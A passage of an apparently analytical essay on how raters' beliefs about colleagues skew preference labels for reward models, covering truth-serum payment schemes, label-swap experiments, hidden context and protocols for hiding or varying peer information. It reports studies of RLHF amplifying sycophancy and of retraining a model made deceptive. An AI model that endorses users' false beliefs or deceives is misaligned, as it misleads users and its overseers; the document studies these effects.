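- Reporting A: 0.4 × log(0.4) + 0.6 × log(0.6), or about −0.67
- Reporting B: 0.4 × log(0.2) + 0.6 × log(0.8), or about −0.78

She does better by reporting A, even though she thinks most colleagues favor B. (The company can add a constant so that nobody has to pay.) But the company has to know the 40% and 20% figures in advance.

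The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, avoids this by asking each rater for her own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards accurate predictions, and it also rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the pool predicted. If 40% of raters choose A but the average prediction is 25%, everyone who chose A scores log(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. Those who chose B score log(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22, because B was less popular than predicted. (The surprisingly popular rule uses the same comparison to pick a group's answer.)

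A rater who expects only 30% of her colleagues to choose A can therefore still score well by reporting A if she thinks the average prediction will be 20%. She expects to score about 0.41 for A and −0.13 for B. Under output agreement, she would have reported B.

The Peer Truth Serum of Faltings and colleagues achieves something similar without requiring predictions. It pays raters for matching a colleague's answer, and pays more when that answer is rare. If A usually gets 25% of answers and B gets 75%, a match on A pays 4 units and a match on B pays 1.33. A rater who favors A and expects 30% of colleagues to choose it earns 1.2 on average by reporting A, and 0.93 by reporting B.

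In this version, however, the organizer publishes the distribution of answers after each round, so raters can see what others chose. This kind of information changed people's judgments in the experiments on displayed votes. A company that pays raters to report their honest opinions could therefore also influence those opinions.

### Shared beliefs and large pools

The Bayesian truth serum assumes that raters share a prior, meaning that they have the same beliefs about the distribution of opinions until they consider their own. Lehmann reports that people in public datasets often have very different priors. This is especially a problem for judgments that depend on what others chose, because raters may disagree about what their colleagues think. Suppose a rater favors A and expects 30% of the pool to choose it, but thinks that most people overestimate A and will predict 50%. She then expects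 a score of about −0.51 for reporting A and 0.34 for reporting B, so she has a reason to report B even though she favors A.

The original version also needs many raters for each question. If someone predicts that 1 in 16 people will choose A, the company needs at least 16 answers to check. Later versions are designed for as few as two or three raters, but even two or three would be a large change for a project like OpenAI's summarization work, which usually collected one label per comparison.

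### Agreeing to be dishonest

Even when the assumptions hold, these payments only make honesty an equilibrium, which means that no rater gains by being dishonest if everyone else is honest. There are usually other equilibria. In the peer-prediction example, suppose all raters report B whatever they think. Each then scores log(0.8), or about −0.22, every time. A rater who switched to A would score log(0.6), or about −0.51, so nobody has a reason to switch. If everyone were honest, the average score would be about −0.54, so the company would pay more for these labels, which contain no information, than for honest ones.

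In a 2014 study described by Lehmann, Gao and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk play a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly. The workers soon coordinated on dishonest answers that paid better, while a group on fixed pay was more truthful. Coordinating was easy because the game displayed the possible earnings and gave players many rounds to learn. Answering honestly in the game also took no effort, whereas a rater on fixed pay has little reason to read two long answers carefully.

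Raters with a shared chat channel could coordinate openly. They might not need to, because many of them could independently think of a simple rule such as "choose the more cautious answer", particularly if the guidelines stress caution.

A simpler approach is to tell people that honest answers will earn them the most, without explaining how the payment works. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. In a study by Weaver and Prelec, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, compared with 44% when they really had to pay. With the assurance about honesty, the hypothetical figure was 47%. But the assurance may be false, because honesty pays best only if others are honest and the payment scheme's assumptions hold. After reviewing more than 25 of these schemes, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet, mainly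 because people find them hard to understand.

An even bigger limitation for preference data is that all these schemes reward raters for reporting their current opinion. A rater who says A to fit in but still prefers B might say B if paid the right way. But if she has come to prefer A because she trusts her colleagues, her honest answer is A, and paying her for honesty won't reveal what she would have thought without them.

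### Advances in 2025 and 2026

Most earlier schemes pay the most, on average, for honest reports, but companies often use cutoffs, such as a bonus for everyone above a certain score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that cutoffs can give raters a reason to gamble. Under the Peer Truth Serum, for example, a rater who needs the highest payment may do better by always reporting the rare answer. With the figures above, an honest rater favors A 25% of the time and then has a 40% chance of a match, so she gets the top payment on 10% of items. If she always reported A, she would get it on 25%.

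Zhang and colleagues look for payment schemes that give raters the best chance of reaching any cutoff when they answer honestly. Their new scheme for two-option questions, enforced agreement, fixes in advance how often each answer can count. Suppose the limit is 50 cautious answers in 100 comparisons, and a rater reports 70. The program changes 20 of them at random before scoring, so she gains nothing by choosing the cautious answer more often just because it is popular. In most of the two-option settings they tested, enforced agreement responded more strongly to raters' effort than the other schemes that reward honesty in this way, even with a simple 50–50 limit.

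The scheme assumes that a rater's own opinion is all she knows about an item. But the rater in the nursing-exam example can favor B and also recognize that her colleagues would be cautious in this case. She could choose the cautious answer here and the direct one elsewhere, keeping the total at 50 while following the majority on each item. Enforced agreement therefore still rewards guessing well about particular cases, even though it removes the reward for a general habit of caution.

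*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) also weakens the assumption of a shared prior, but for AI models rather than people. In its method, a model's answer earns a higher score if it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when the models have different priors, provided there are enough models and their priors come from the same population. They also used the scores to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters.

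Training may avoid one problem Lehmann found with people, because a model can learn to increase its score without understanding an explanation of the payment. But the improvement was in accuracy on questions with known answers, which moral comparisons lack. The condition about priors may also fail for human raters if a company combines several rater pools. Two vendors with different guidelines could give their raters systematically different beliefs about what others choose, and hiring more raters from both wouldn't make those beliefs come from one population.

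## What reward models learn from socially contingent labels

The developer fits a reward model to the raters' labels, whether the raters answer honestly or try to match each other. The reward gap between two answers equals the log odds of the observed vote, so anything that inflates the majority also inflates the gap. If raters' beliefs about each other are correct, the gap is multiplied by the earlier factor of 1/(1 − λ). For a private split of 55–45 and a susceptibility (λ) of 0.5, it doubles from 0.20 to 0.40. At the rough λ of 0.25 from the Reddit experiment, it grows by a third.

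### Why a contested question can look settled

A standard reward model, which uses the Bradley-Terry model, can express disagreement among raters only by shrinking the gap between two responses' scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is true even when the developer trains on the split votes instead of the majority. Inflating the gap therefore hides some of the disagreement. A reward model trained on these raters' labels would look the same as one trained on labels from independent raters who really split 60–40.

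Training the chatbot then makes the difference larger. In the earlier example with β = 10, a gap of 0.20 led the chatbot to give A 88% of the time. A gap of 0.40 raises this to 98%. Users who ask about the nursing exam would almost never get the answer that 45% of raters privately prefer.

λ probably varies by topic, as Deutchman and colleagues' results suggest. If it were the same for every question, the developer could correct for the inflated gaps by choosing a smaller β, because doubling every gap has the same effect as doubling β. But suppose λ is 0.5 when raters judge whether an answer is polite and zero when they judge whether its advice is safe. Only the gaps for politeness double, so the reward model could favor a slightly politer answer over a safer one that raters would privately choose.

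### Training on swapped labels

Reward models can be trained on many bad labels before the usual tests show a problem. Wu, whose choice-blindness experiment showed how rarely people notice a switched answer, also trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on Anthropic's public dataset. It had 160,800 comparisons for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training comparisons and left the test set unchanged.

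Wu measured the reward signal as the average gap between the reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers. Wu estimates that this gap halved for the smaller model when 16.3% of labels were swapped, and for the larger one when 32.6% were. Accuracy, which is how often the reward model scores the preferred answer higher, hardly changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

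However, at 10% the smaller model already ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy barely changed, so some of these reversals must have corrected mistakes while others introduced them. The smaller model's scores also depended more on answer length as the labels got worse.

The damage depended heavily on which labels Wu swapped. In another test, Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Swapping the clear pairs left the signal largely intact, while swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed it. The smaller model reversed 23% of its rankings when the clear pairs were swapped and 40% when the close pairs were. Beliefs about peers probably also affect close comparisons most. But Wu swapped every label in the closest 30%, whereas seeing the vote in the Reddit experiment changed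 only about six verdicts per 100.

Wu also used best-of-N selection to check whether damaged reward models choose worse answers. In this method, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then had each reward model pick from sets of 1 to 64 answers. The reward model trained on the original labels graded the picks.

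When the grading model also chose the answer, having more answers to choose from raised the grade by 0.335. A model trained with 50% of its labels swapped chose no better than random. But every damaged model's own scores kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

### What random swaps leave out

Random swaps affect both labels at the same rate, so they move a vote toward 50–50 and, at swap rates below 50%, never past it. Swapping 10% of the labels turns a 55–45 vote into 54–46 and shrinks the reward gap from 0.20 to 0.16. This makes settled questions look more contested, whereas conformity among raters with correct beliefs about their colleagues makes contested questions look more settled. If raters share a mistaken belief about their colleagues, conformity can reverse the sign of the gap.

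Social influence would also be hard to detect with Wu's tests, because the test labels and the grading model came from the same dataset as the training labels. If the raters behind the training labels expected caution, those behind the test labels probably did too. Social influence could even increase measured accuracy. In the earlier example, a shared belief that 80% of colleagues choose A raised A's share of the labels from 55% to 71%, so a reward model that favors A would match more labels.

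Collecting more labels doesn't remove a bias that consistently favors one answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* illustrates this with raters distressed by their work. Its argument is a hypothesis and its numbers are illustrative, but the same arithmetic applies to bias from raters' beliefs about their peers. Suppose raters would split evenly between two answers, but something makes the raters behind 20% of the labels 15 percentage points more likely to choose A. With enough labels, the vote settles at 53–47 for A, and the reward gap between the answers rises from zero to 0.12. With β = 10, that gap raises a chatbot's chance of giving A from 50% to 77%.

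Raters who copy each other produce correlated labels, which is a separate problem. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels are about as informative as 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the size of the bias, but it makes estimates of the bias much less precise.

### Small tilts that grow in training

No published experiment seems to have trained a reward model on labels that raters gave under different beliefs about their peers. The closest evidence comes from research on style bias. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) started with 71,600 comparisons and removed those that contained lists. The reward model trained on the rest had almost no bias toward lists. Given two answers that were identical except that one used a list, it chose the one with the list 51% of the time.

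The researchers then added a few comparisons in which the answer with a list always won. Adding 0.14% (about 100 comparisons) raised the figure to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% (about 500) raised it to 77.5%. When they trained a chatbot with several of their reward models, it wrote more lists and bold text each time, even with the reward model that had no added comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows how a reward model can learn a general preference for a feature from a small number of consistent labels. If raters choose caution on moral dilemmas because they expect their colleagues to, the reward model may also learn to favor caution in cases where nobody thought about colleagues. But the experiment doesn't show that a few hundred socially contingent labels would have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues had removed all other evidence about lists, so nothing in the data opposed the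 comparisons they added, whereas in a real dataset many raters would still choose direct answers over cautious ones. They also tested pairs that differed only in the use of lists, where even a slight preference decides the result.

Reward models may also amplify people's leanings in ordinary preference data. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied four reward models trained on the same public collection. When only one of two answers in the training data used technical jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. When only one used structured formatting such as lists, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

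The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with the choices of people who judged the same pairs. The reward models had apparently learned to rely on features that people mildly disliked. The training data evidently had some influence, because retraining the models on examples in which the answer with the feature was rejected reduced their disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. The correlations don't prove, however, that the tilt in the training data was the cause.

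*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that systematic errors in how raters used a graded preference scale made little difference to a reward model, while random noise gradually made it worse. One possible reason is that misusing the scale changes how strongly a rater seems to prefer an answer but not which one she prefers. A belief that colleagues favor caution is more dangerous because it consistently pushes labels toward cautious answers.

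### When training amplifies the bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when biased labels make a chatbot's behavior worse. They paired answers that endorse a user's false belief with answers that correct it, and averaged the log odds that raters prefer the endorsing answer across all such pairs. If the average is positive and the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, endorsing answers get higher rewards on average, and light training makes the chatbot endorse false beliefs more often. Under heavier training, a few answers with extreme scores can change the result.

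They also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they scored 64 answers that endorsed the user's suggestion and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, which matches the theory's prediction.

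The same reasoning applies to cautious and direct answers. If all raters believe that 80% of their colleagues choose the cautious answer, and λ is 0.5, the belief adds 0.69 to the log odds of choosing the cautious answer in every pair. Training would then make the chatbot more cautious even if almost two-thirds of raters privately preferred direct answers. With λ = 0.25, the same would happen if fewer than about 59% preferred direct answers. A fairly modest λ could therefore reverse the direction of training on a contested question if raters share the same mistaken belief.

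### Peer beliefs as hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Its examples include who the rater is and whether she was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. A rater's belief about her colleagues is also hidden context, because the reward model receives only the prompt and the answer.

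If the dataset covers all pairs equally, standard preference learning provably combines labels with different hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating each of the other answers. With two answers, the one with more votes gets the higher reward. With three or more, the ranking of any two also depends on how each does against the rest.

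For example, suppose the nursing-exam question has a third answer, C, which tells the user to report the friend immediately without talking to her. Two equally large rater pools have the same private views and a λ of 0.5. Raters in the first pool believe that 80% of their colleagues would choose A over either alternative, and that their colleagues are evenly split between B and C. Raters in the second pool believe their colleagues are evenly split on every pair of answers.

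| Comparison | Private share | First pool | Second pool | Combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 40% | 57% | 40% | 49% |
| A over C | 70% | 82% | 70% | 76% |
| B over C | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

B beats A in the combined labels, and 60% of raters privately prefer B. But A wins 62% of its comparisons on average and B wins 61%, so the reward model gives A the higher score. If nobody had expected caution, A would have averaged 55% and B 65%. The first pool's belief helped A partly by increasing its lead over C, although few raters wanted C.

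Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking generally matches the answers' average value to raters if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. A belief that consistently leads raters to favor cautious answers violates this condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

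Even that average would be the wrong target for a developer who wants raters' private views. It would include the influence of raters' beliefs about each other, and the developer wants to know what they would have chosen without it.

### What distributional reward models can recover

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting hidden context with distributional preference learning, in which a reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. One version produces a mean and a variance for each answer. They calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that differences between answers explain, and attribute the rest to hidden context.

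The test used Anthropic's data, in which some labels were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. The mean-and-variance version had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels. On the mixed data, where the two kinds of label were not marked, r² fell to 0.53. The method could therefore detect a variable that nobody had recorded.

The extra information also helped with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer on 25% of these prompts. With another version of the method, scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13%. Other distributional models also capture some disagreement. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its learned distributions were more likely to have multiple peaks when repeated human ratings were more divided.

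If raters hold different beliefs about their colleagues, such a model might produce a wider range of scores for cautious answers. But the width wouldn't show whether raters disagreed about the answer or about each other. If all raters share the same belief, perhaps because they read the same guidelines, that belief shifts the whole range without widening it, so there is no sign of a problem.

Pairwise comparisons also contain less information about variation than these models seem to extract. Fang and colleagues show that multiplying the mean and standard deviation of every answer's score by the same number doesn't change the predicted choices, so the comparisons can't establish the absolute size of the variation. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a broad class of statistical methods can't reliably estimate how much reward gaps vary between raters without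 information about the raters. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reports that pairwise choices can't reveal correlations between the values of different answers, but choices of the best of three can. A figure such as r² therefore depends partly on the model's assumptions, including that the scores of the two answers vary independently.

Fang and colleagues solve the problem of scale by adding two labels, called anchors, to each answer. One records whether the answer meets a low standard of quality, and the other whether it meets a high one. They prove that these anchors are enough to determine the mean and variance if scores are normally distributed. But if the same raters supply the anchors and the comparisons, their beliefs about colleagues could affect both. Fang and colleagues instead took anchors from other reward models and AI judges, which may have biases of their own. Elle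 (2025) found in *Reward Model Perspectives* that seven open reward models tended to favor the opinions of the same demographic groups.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that a 50–50 vote from anonymous raters who each answer once could mean that everyone is unsure, that there are two firm camps, or that nobody has a preference but the form requires a choice. Letting raters abstain reveals how many have no preference. Asking the same raters again reveals lasting disagreement, because when disagreement lasts, two answers from the same rater differ less often than answers from two different raters.

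However, raters can also disagree persistently because they hold lasting beliefs about what other raters choose. Suppose every rater privately leans toward A with a 55% chance of choosing it, and λ is 0.5. Half believe that 80% of other raters choose A, and half believe that 20% do. Two different raters would disagree about 50% of the time, while one rater asked twice would give different answers about 44% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues' method would correctly detect lasting disagreement. But if the developer interpreted it as a difference in values and trained a separate reward model for each half, the two models would differ only because of what the raters believed about each other.

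## Whether to hide, fix, vary or measure peer information

A developer can't remove the effect of raters' beliefs about their colleagues from labels it already has, but it can control some of what future raters learn about each other. It can hide peer information, so that raters work alone and see no votes or agreement scores. It can fix the information by showing every rater the same figure, such as "80% of raters chose A". It can vary the figure at random and estimate how much the labels change. Or it can measure raters' beliefs by asking for their own view and, separately, a forecast of what others will choose. The developer can combine these protocols, and can also record each rater's answer before they see or discuss anyone else's.

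### Working alone

Hiding peer information is a sensible default. In experiments, seeing others' votes changed both how people labeled documents and their moral verdicts, and a rater who never sees a count can't react to it. Hiding votes also stops one rater's mistake from spreading, and it doesn't require extra labels or telling raters anything false. If the company hides agreement scores too, raters have less reason to guess what others chose. The company can still calculate agreement for its own use, but raters may work out what it rewards if colleagues with unusual answers keep losing work.

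However, raters who can't see their colleagues' votes can still guess them. In the running example with a susceptibility (λ) of 0.5, if raters all guess that 80% of their colleagues choose A, A's share of the labels rises from 55% to 71%.

In that case, hiding is worse than telling raters the truth. If the company knew that 55% privately favored A and convinced everyone of it, A's share would fall to 57%. In practice the company would know only the labels, 71% of which favor A. Showing even that figure would reduce A's share to 66%, because it is lower than what raters had assumed. Hiding therefore works best when raters assume little about each other, or when their assumptions are roughly right.

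### One figure for everyone

Suppose half the raters believe 80% of their colleagues choose A and the other half believe 20% do. Showing everyone the same figure makes their beliefs more alike, so the developer is less likely to mistake a difference in beliefs for a difference in values. Their beliefs probably won't become identical, because people often move only partway toward a figure they see. If every rater moved halfway toward a displayed 50%, their beliefs would be 65% and 35%, and the gap in their labels would shrink from 33 points to 15.

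The company's choice of figure affects the result. If raters fully believe the figure, displaying 80% instead of 20% raises A's share of the labels from 38% to 71%. The company couldn't tell from the labels which figure was right to use.

Showing raters an even split would misreport what their peers chose in most comparisons, although an even split has no effect on labels in the formula. Raters who read that half their colleagues chose an obviously bad answer would soon stop believing the display. Haaland, König and colleagues (2024), in *Information Experiments*, warn that a figure too far from what people expect can lose credibility. A 50% figure also implies that the question is contested, which may make raters less confident or lead them to read more carefully.

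The company could display the real tally instead, but early votes would then influence later ones, and a small lead could grow. To prevent this, it would have to take the tally from raters who saw no figure and then keep it fixed. That tally would still reflect any guesses those raters had made about each other.

### Different figures at random

Varying the figure is the only one of the four protocols that can estimate λ on its own. Suppose a company randomly shows half of its raters a figure of 80% for A and the other half 20%, and the first group chooses A 71% of the time and the second 38%. These shares give a λ of about 0.5, as they did for the two pools that held different beliefs. Those pools could also have differed in their private views, but with random assignment the two groups differ only by chance before they see the figure.

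The two figures are equally far from 50% in log odds, so the midpoint of the labels' log odds estimates what raters would choose if they believed others were evenly split. That midpoint is (0.90 − 0.49) / 2, or about 0.20, which corresponds to 55%.

With 100 raters per figure, the 95% ranges are still wide, at about 0.3 to 0.7 for λ and 48% to 62% for the share at an even split. With 1,000, they narrow to about 0.43 to 0.57 for λ and 53% to 57% for the share.

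Few companies could afford 2,000 labels for every comparison. They could instead spread the random figures over many comparisons and estimate one λ for each topic. One way is to add λ · logit(q), where q is the displayed share, to the Bradley-Terry formula during fitting and leave that term out when scoring answers. This follows from the formula, but no one seems to have published a test of it with a reward model.

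A developer who skips this correction still gets some protection, because the high and low figures mostly cancel out. The average of 71% and 38% is 54.5%, very close to 55%. They cancel less exactly on lopsided questions. If 90% privately favor A, the two groups give it 95% and 82%, for an average of 88%.

The estimate depends on the formula being right, which the company can check by showing a third group of raters a figure of 50%. If that group doesn't choose A about 55% of the time, the formula is wrong or raters don't believe the figures.

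The estimate can be badly wrong if raters don't fully believe the figures they are shown. Suppose raters arrive thinking that 70% of their colleagues choose A, and move only halfway toward the figure they see. Those who see 80% then believe 75%, and those who see 20% believe 45%. Under these beliefs, the same labels imply a λ of about 1.07, and only 43% of raters would choose A if they thought their colleagues were evenly split. The developer, having assumed that raters believed the figures, would have wrongly concluded that most prefer A.

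To catch this, the company can ask raters what share they now think chose A, and use their answers in place of the displayed figures. Some raters may repeat the number they just saw. Haaland and colleagues suggest asking on a different scale and testing whether irrelevant numbers have a similar effect. Testing irrelevant numbers seems worthwhile here, since participants in earlier experiments followed norms that they knew were arbitrary.

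A rater who has just learned that her colleagues are evenly split may also answer differently from one who never thinks about them.

A group that sees no figure would give a rough estimate of the influence that remains when a company hides all peer information. If 62% of that group choose A, for example, the formula implies that they are acting as if they believed 64% of their colleagues choose A. But the formula gives the same result whether raters have guessed 64% or aren't thinking about colleagues and would react to any figure by reading more carefully. Haaland and colleagues recommend comparing groups that all receive some information to isolate the effect of a belief, and including a group without information to find out what happens if people learn nothing.

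### Real counts instead of invented figures

If a company tells some raters that 80% of their colleagues chose A and tells others that 20% did, at least one of the figures is false. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive (2008)* explains why many economists object to deceiving participants. Laboratories often recruit from the same group of people, so a lie in one experiment can make participants distrust the instructions in the next. A company that uses the same raters for months has a similar problem, and it also needs them to trust its guidelines.

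The company can vary the information honestly by drawing ten earlier raters at random for each new rater and showing how those ten voted. If 55% of the earlier raters chose A, at least seven of the ten will have chosen it in about 27% of draws, and at most three in about 10%.

The disadvantage is that most draws are close to an even split, so the company would need four or five times as many labels to estimate λ as precisely as with figures of 80% and 20%. Raters may also reasonably give less weight to ten people than to a percentage of the whole pool, in which case the estimate would be the λ for small samples.

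If a company looks for ten raters of whom eight chose A and shows only those, the count is accurate but misleads anyone who assumes the ten are typical. The USC Schaeffer Center's *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* describes a survey of 788 experimental economists, who considered strategically omitting relevant information one of the most deceptive practices on the list, along with using confederates. The Duke researchers' counts without totals are open to a milder version of this objection. A company can avoid it by choosing the ten at random and telling raters so.

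### An opinion and a forecast

The rater in the nursing-exam example has only one click, so she can't separately report which answer she thinks is better and how she expects other raters to choose. If the company asked her which answer is better and what percentage of other raters will choose A, she could answer "B" and "80%". The developer would then have a record of her belief about her colleagues (q).

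Vicarious annotation means asking raters how others would label an item. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a way to break down disagreement. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues had earlier collected 2,310 comments on American political news videos for *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), and planned for 20 people to judge each one. They asked Democrats, Republicans and Independents whether a comment offended them and whether it would offend people from the other two groups.

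The predictions were often wrong, and Republicans made the least accurate ones. For example, Republicans expected Independents to be offended by a comment that Trump and others associated with "the insurrection" should be in prison, but Independents were not. A wrong prediction is still useful for measuring q, because a rater's label depends on what she believes about her colleagues, whether or not she is right. Accuracy matters only if the company wants to use the predictions as evidence of what other people think.

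Raters may not separate their own reactions from the reactions they expect of others. In *Annotators with Attitudes (2021)*, people rated how offensive posts seemed "to you" and how offensive they could seem "to anyone". The two ratings correlated at 0.86 overall and 0.70 for vulgar posts, and the researchers averaged them into one score. People may have treated the questions as the same, or they may have expected others to share their reactions. "Anyone" is also vague, since a post can offend somebody without offending most people. It would be clearer to ask what percentage of other raters would find the post offensive.

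The forecast question might also remind raters of their colleagues and so create the influence it is meant to measure. Plaß tested something similar in *Variations in the Two-Step Norm Elicitation Procedure*. In that study, 438 people in Britain decided how to divide £2.50 with a stranger, rated how appropriate a fair split was, and predicted the most common rating. Whether they answered these questions before or after deciding made no significant difference to how many shared fairly. *Norm elicitation in within-subject designs*, by D'Adda, Drouvelis and Nosenzo, likewise found little evidence of order effects in a bribery game. But Plaß cites several earlier experiments in which asking first did change behavior, and with groups of about 110 people, Plaß's study could easily have missed a modest effect.

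Recording the rater's own view first therefore seems safer. This fully protects only the first comparison, because after that she will expect to be asked for a forecast. A company could reduce this problem by asking for forecasts in a separate session, or by asking only some of its raters.

Paying for accurate forecasts may also help. In Plaß's experiment, 41% of participants correctly predicted the most common rating when a correct answer paid 25p, compared with 28% when it paid nothing. But the company should pay only for the forecast, because a bonus for an opinion that matches other people's would be output agreement.

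Asking a rater to forecast others' votes doesn't remove the influence of her belief about them, since the view she reports as her own may already reflect it. The developer also can't estimate λ by checking whether raters who forecast more votes for A choose A more often, because people often assume that others agree with them. Suppose nobody's belief affects their label, but raters who choose A forecast 65% of votes for A and raters who choose B forecast 45% for A. Labels and forecasts would be correlated even though λ is zero. Forecasts are more useful when the developer also shows raters random figures, which change their beliefs for a reason unrelated to their own views.

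### Answering before the reveal

A company could ask raters for an answer before and after showing them the votes, as Chen and colleagues did in the Reddit experiment. It could then train on the first answers, which the votes shown for that comparison can't have affected, and use the second answers to study how much the votes influence raters.

To interpret the second answers, the company needs a comparison group that answers twice without seeing a tally, as in the Reddit experiment. A few of Chen and colleagues' participants complained that repeating a judgment without new information seemed pointless. Committing to a first answer may also make people more resistant to influence, as it seems to have done for Deutsch and Gerard's students. The change between a rater's two answers could therefore underestimate how much a tally would have influenced her if she had seen it first.

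The first answers have problems too, because they still include her guesses about colleagues, and those guesses will be better informed after a few reveals. If she learns that her colleagues usually favor caution, her first answer to the next comparison may change. Showing the results only at the end of a batch would limit this. A first answer also isn't necessarily a firm preference. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who would choose A in 75% of contexts, and argue that this can be a weak but real preference worth training on, but you can't tell from a single answer that the preference is weak.

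A browser plugin that Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Collab* partly follows the answer-first principle. People use it to mark the parts of a video that look like deepfakes (footage faked with AI). The design guidelines say people should make their first annotations before seeing anyone else's. However, by default the tool highlights the regions that others have marked, and hides only their labels and confidence until the user hovers over a region. Users can therefore decide independently what is wrong with a region, but the highlights influence where they look. The equivalent for raters would be to highlight the sentences that colleagues objected to without showing the objections.

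Zhang and colleagues tested the tool for a week with 90 people and 240 videos, half of them fake. People who could see the combined marks of others had an F1 score of 0.883, compared with 0.795 for people who couldn't. Hiding others' judgments completely may therefore not be best when a question has a known answer. But people who saw the marks also annotated an average of 191 videos, compared with 62 for those who didn't. The researchers counted unmarked videos as judged real, so some of the difference in scores may have come from marking more videos rather than judging them better.

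### Discussion followed by a private vote

Raters who work alone may never find out that they disagree because they read the instructions differently. Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) used discussion to address this in *Annotator in the Loop*. They hired two groups of four people to label 11,973 online comments for six attributes, including compassion and moral outrage. In three 90-minute training sessions, the groups discussed practice examples and helped revise the definitions. They then labeled comments individually and met weekly to go over their results and difficult cases.

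The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On the five attributes they could compare, alpha was 0.248 higher on average than in an earlier dataset from crowd workers who had no contact with each other. For moral outrage, it was 0.53, compared with 0.30 in the earlier dataset.

Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge that alpha doesn't measure the quality of labels. They didn't randomly assign people to discuss or work alone. Their annotators had passed interviews and received much more training than the crowd workers, and none identified as politically centrist or right of center, so the higher agreement could have several causes. One annotator said the meetings showed that they were "all, more or less, on the same page". Being on the same page is helpful if it means they understood the definitions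 the same way, but learning that others agree is also peer information.

If raters vote privately after a discussion, they don't have to agree out loud, but private voting doesn't undo any changes in their views. A company that uses discussion should therefore record private answers both before and after it, and shouldn't treat labels from the same group as fully independent. Alternatively, it could let raters discuss what the instructions mean, using practice items that won't go into the dataset, but not the comparisons they will label.

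### Which protocol for which role

The right protocol depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have. If they extend the designers' judgment, it makes sense for the company to fix information about the designers and hide colleagues' votes. Every rater can see the same guidelines and the designers' answers to the same examples. Coyne's example of a suitable question is "Which best fits company policy?"

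When raters provide evidence about facts, the company should first collect their answers independently. It can then let raters see or discuss each other's answers if tests with known answers show that this improves accuracy. When raters are a sample of a community's opinion, it is better to hide votes and ask raters for their own views, then ask them separately to predict what others think. Coyne argues that agreement between raters is the wrong quality check in this case, because raters from a divided community should disagree.

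Raters who exercise authority have a stronger claim to be informed and to discuss the question, and then to vote privately. Showing them randomly varied peer figures during that vote would be hard to defend, because the company would be influencing a decision that is supposed to bind it. The company could estimate λ on practice items instead.

One comparison may involve several roles. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and designing a process for each. For the nursing exam, a company could replace the single comparison with three questions: whether each answer describes the reporting rules correctly, whether it follows company policy on giving advice, and which answer better balances loyalty and patient safety. Only the last requires a moral judgment that the company might not want to settle itself.

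### Costs and strength of evidence

In *D3CODE (2024)*, raters typically took 13 minutes to judge the offensiveness of 40 items, or about 20 seconds each. If predicting other people's answers took another five seconds per item, it would add a quarter to that time, but a much smaller share to the time needed to compare two long AI answers. Weerasooriya and colleagues paid each rater 10 cents per comment for a personal judgment and predictions about other groups, so 20 raters cost $2 per comment.

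Discussion costs much more. If Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' eight annotators all worked their planned 17 hours a week for ten weeks, they worked 1,360 hours in total. At the base rate of $15 an hour, that is about $20,000, or $1.70 per comment, not counting the researchers' time.

| Protocol | Extra cost | Directly tested | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | None | Displayed votes change labels and moral verdicts | Raters' own guesses have little effect |
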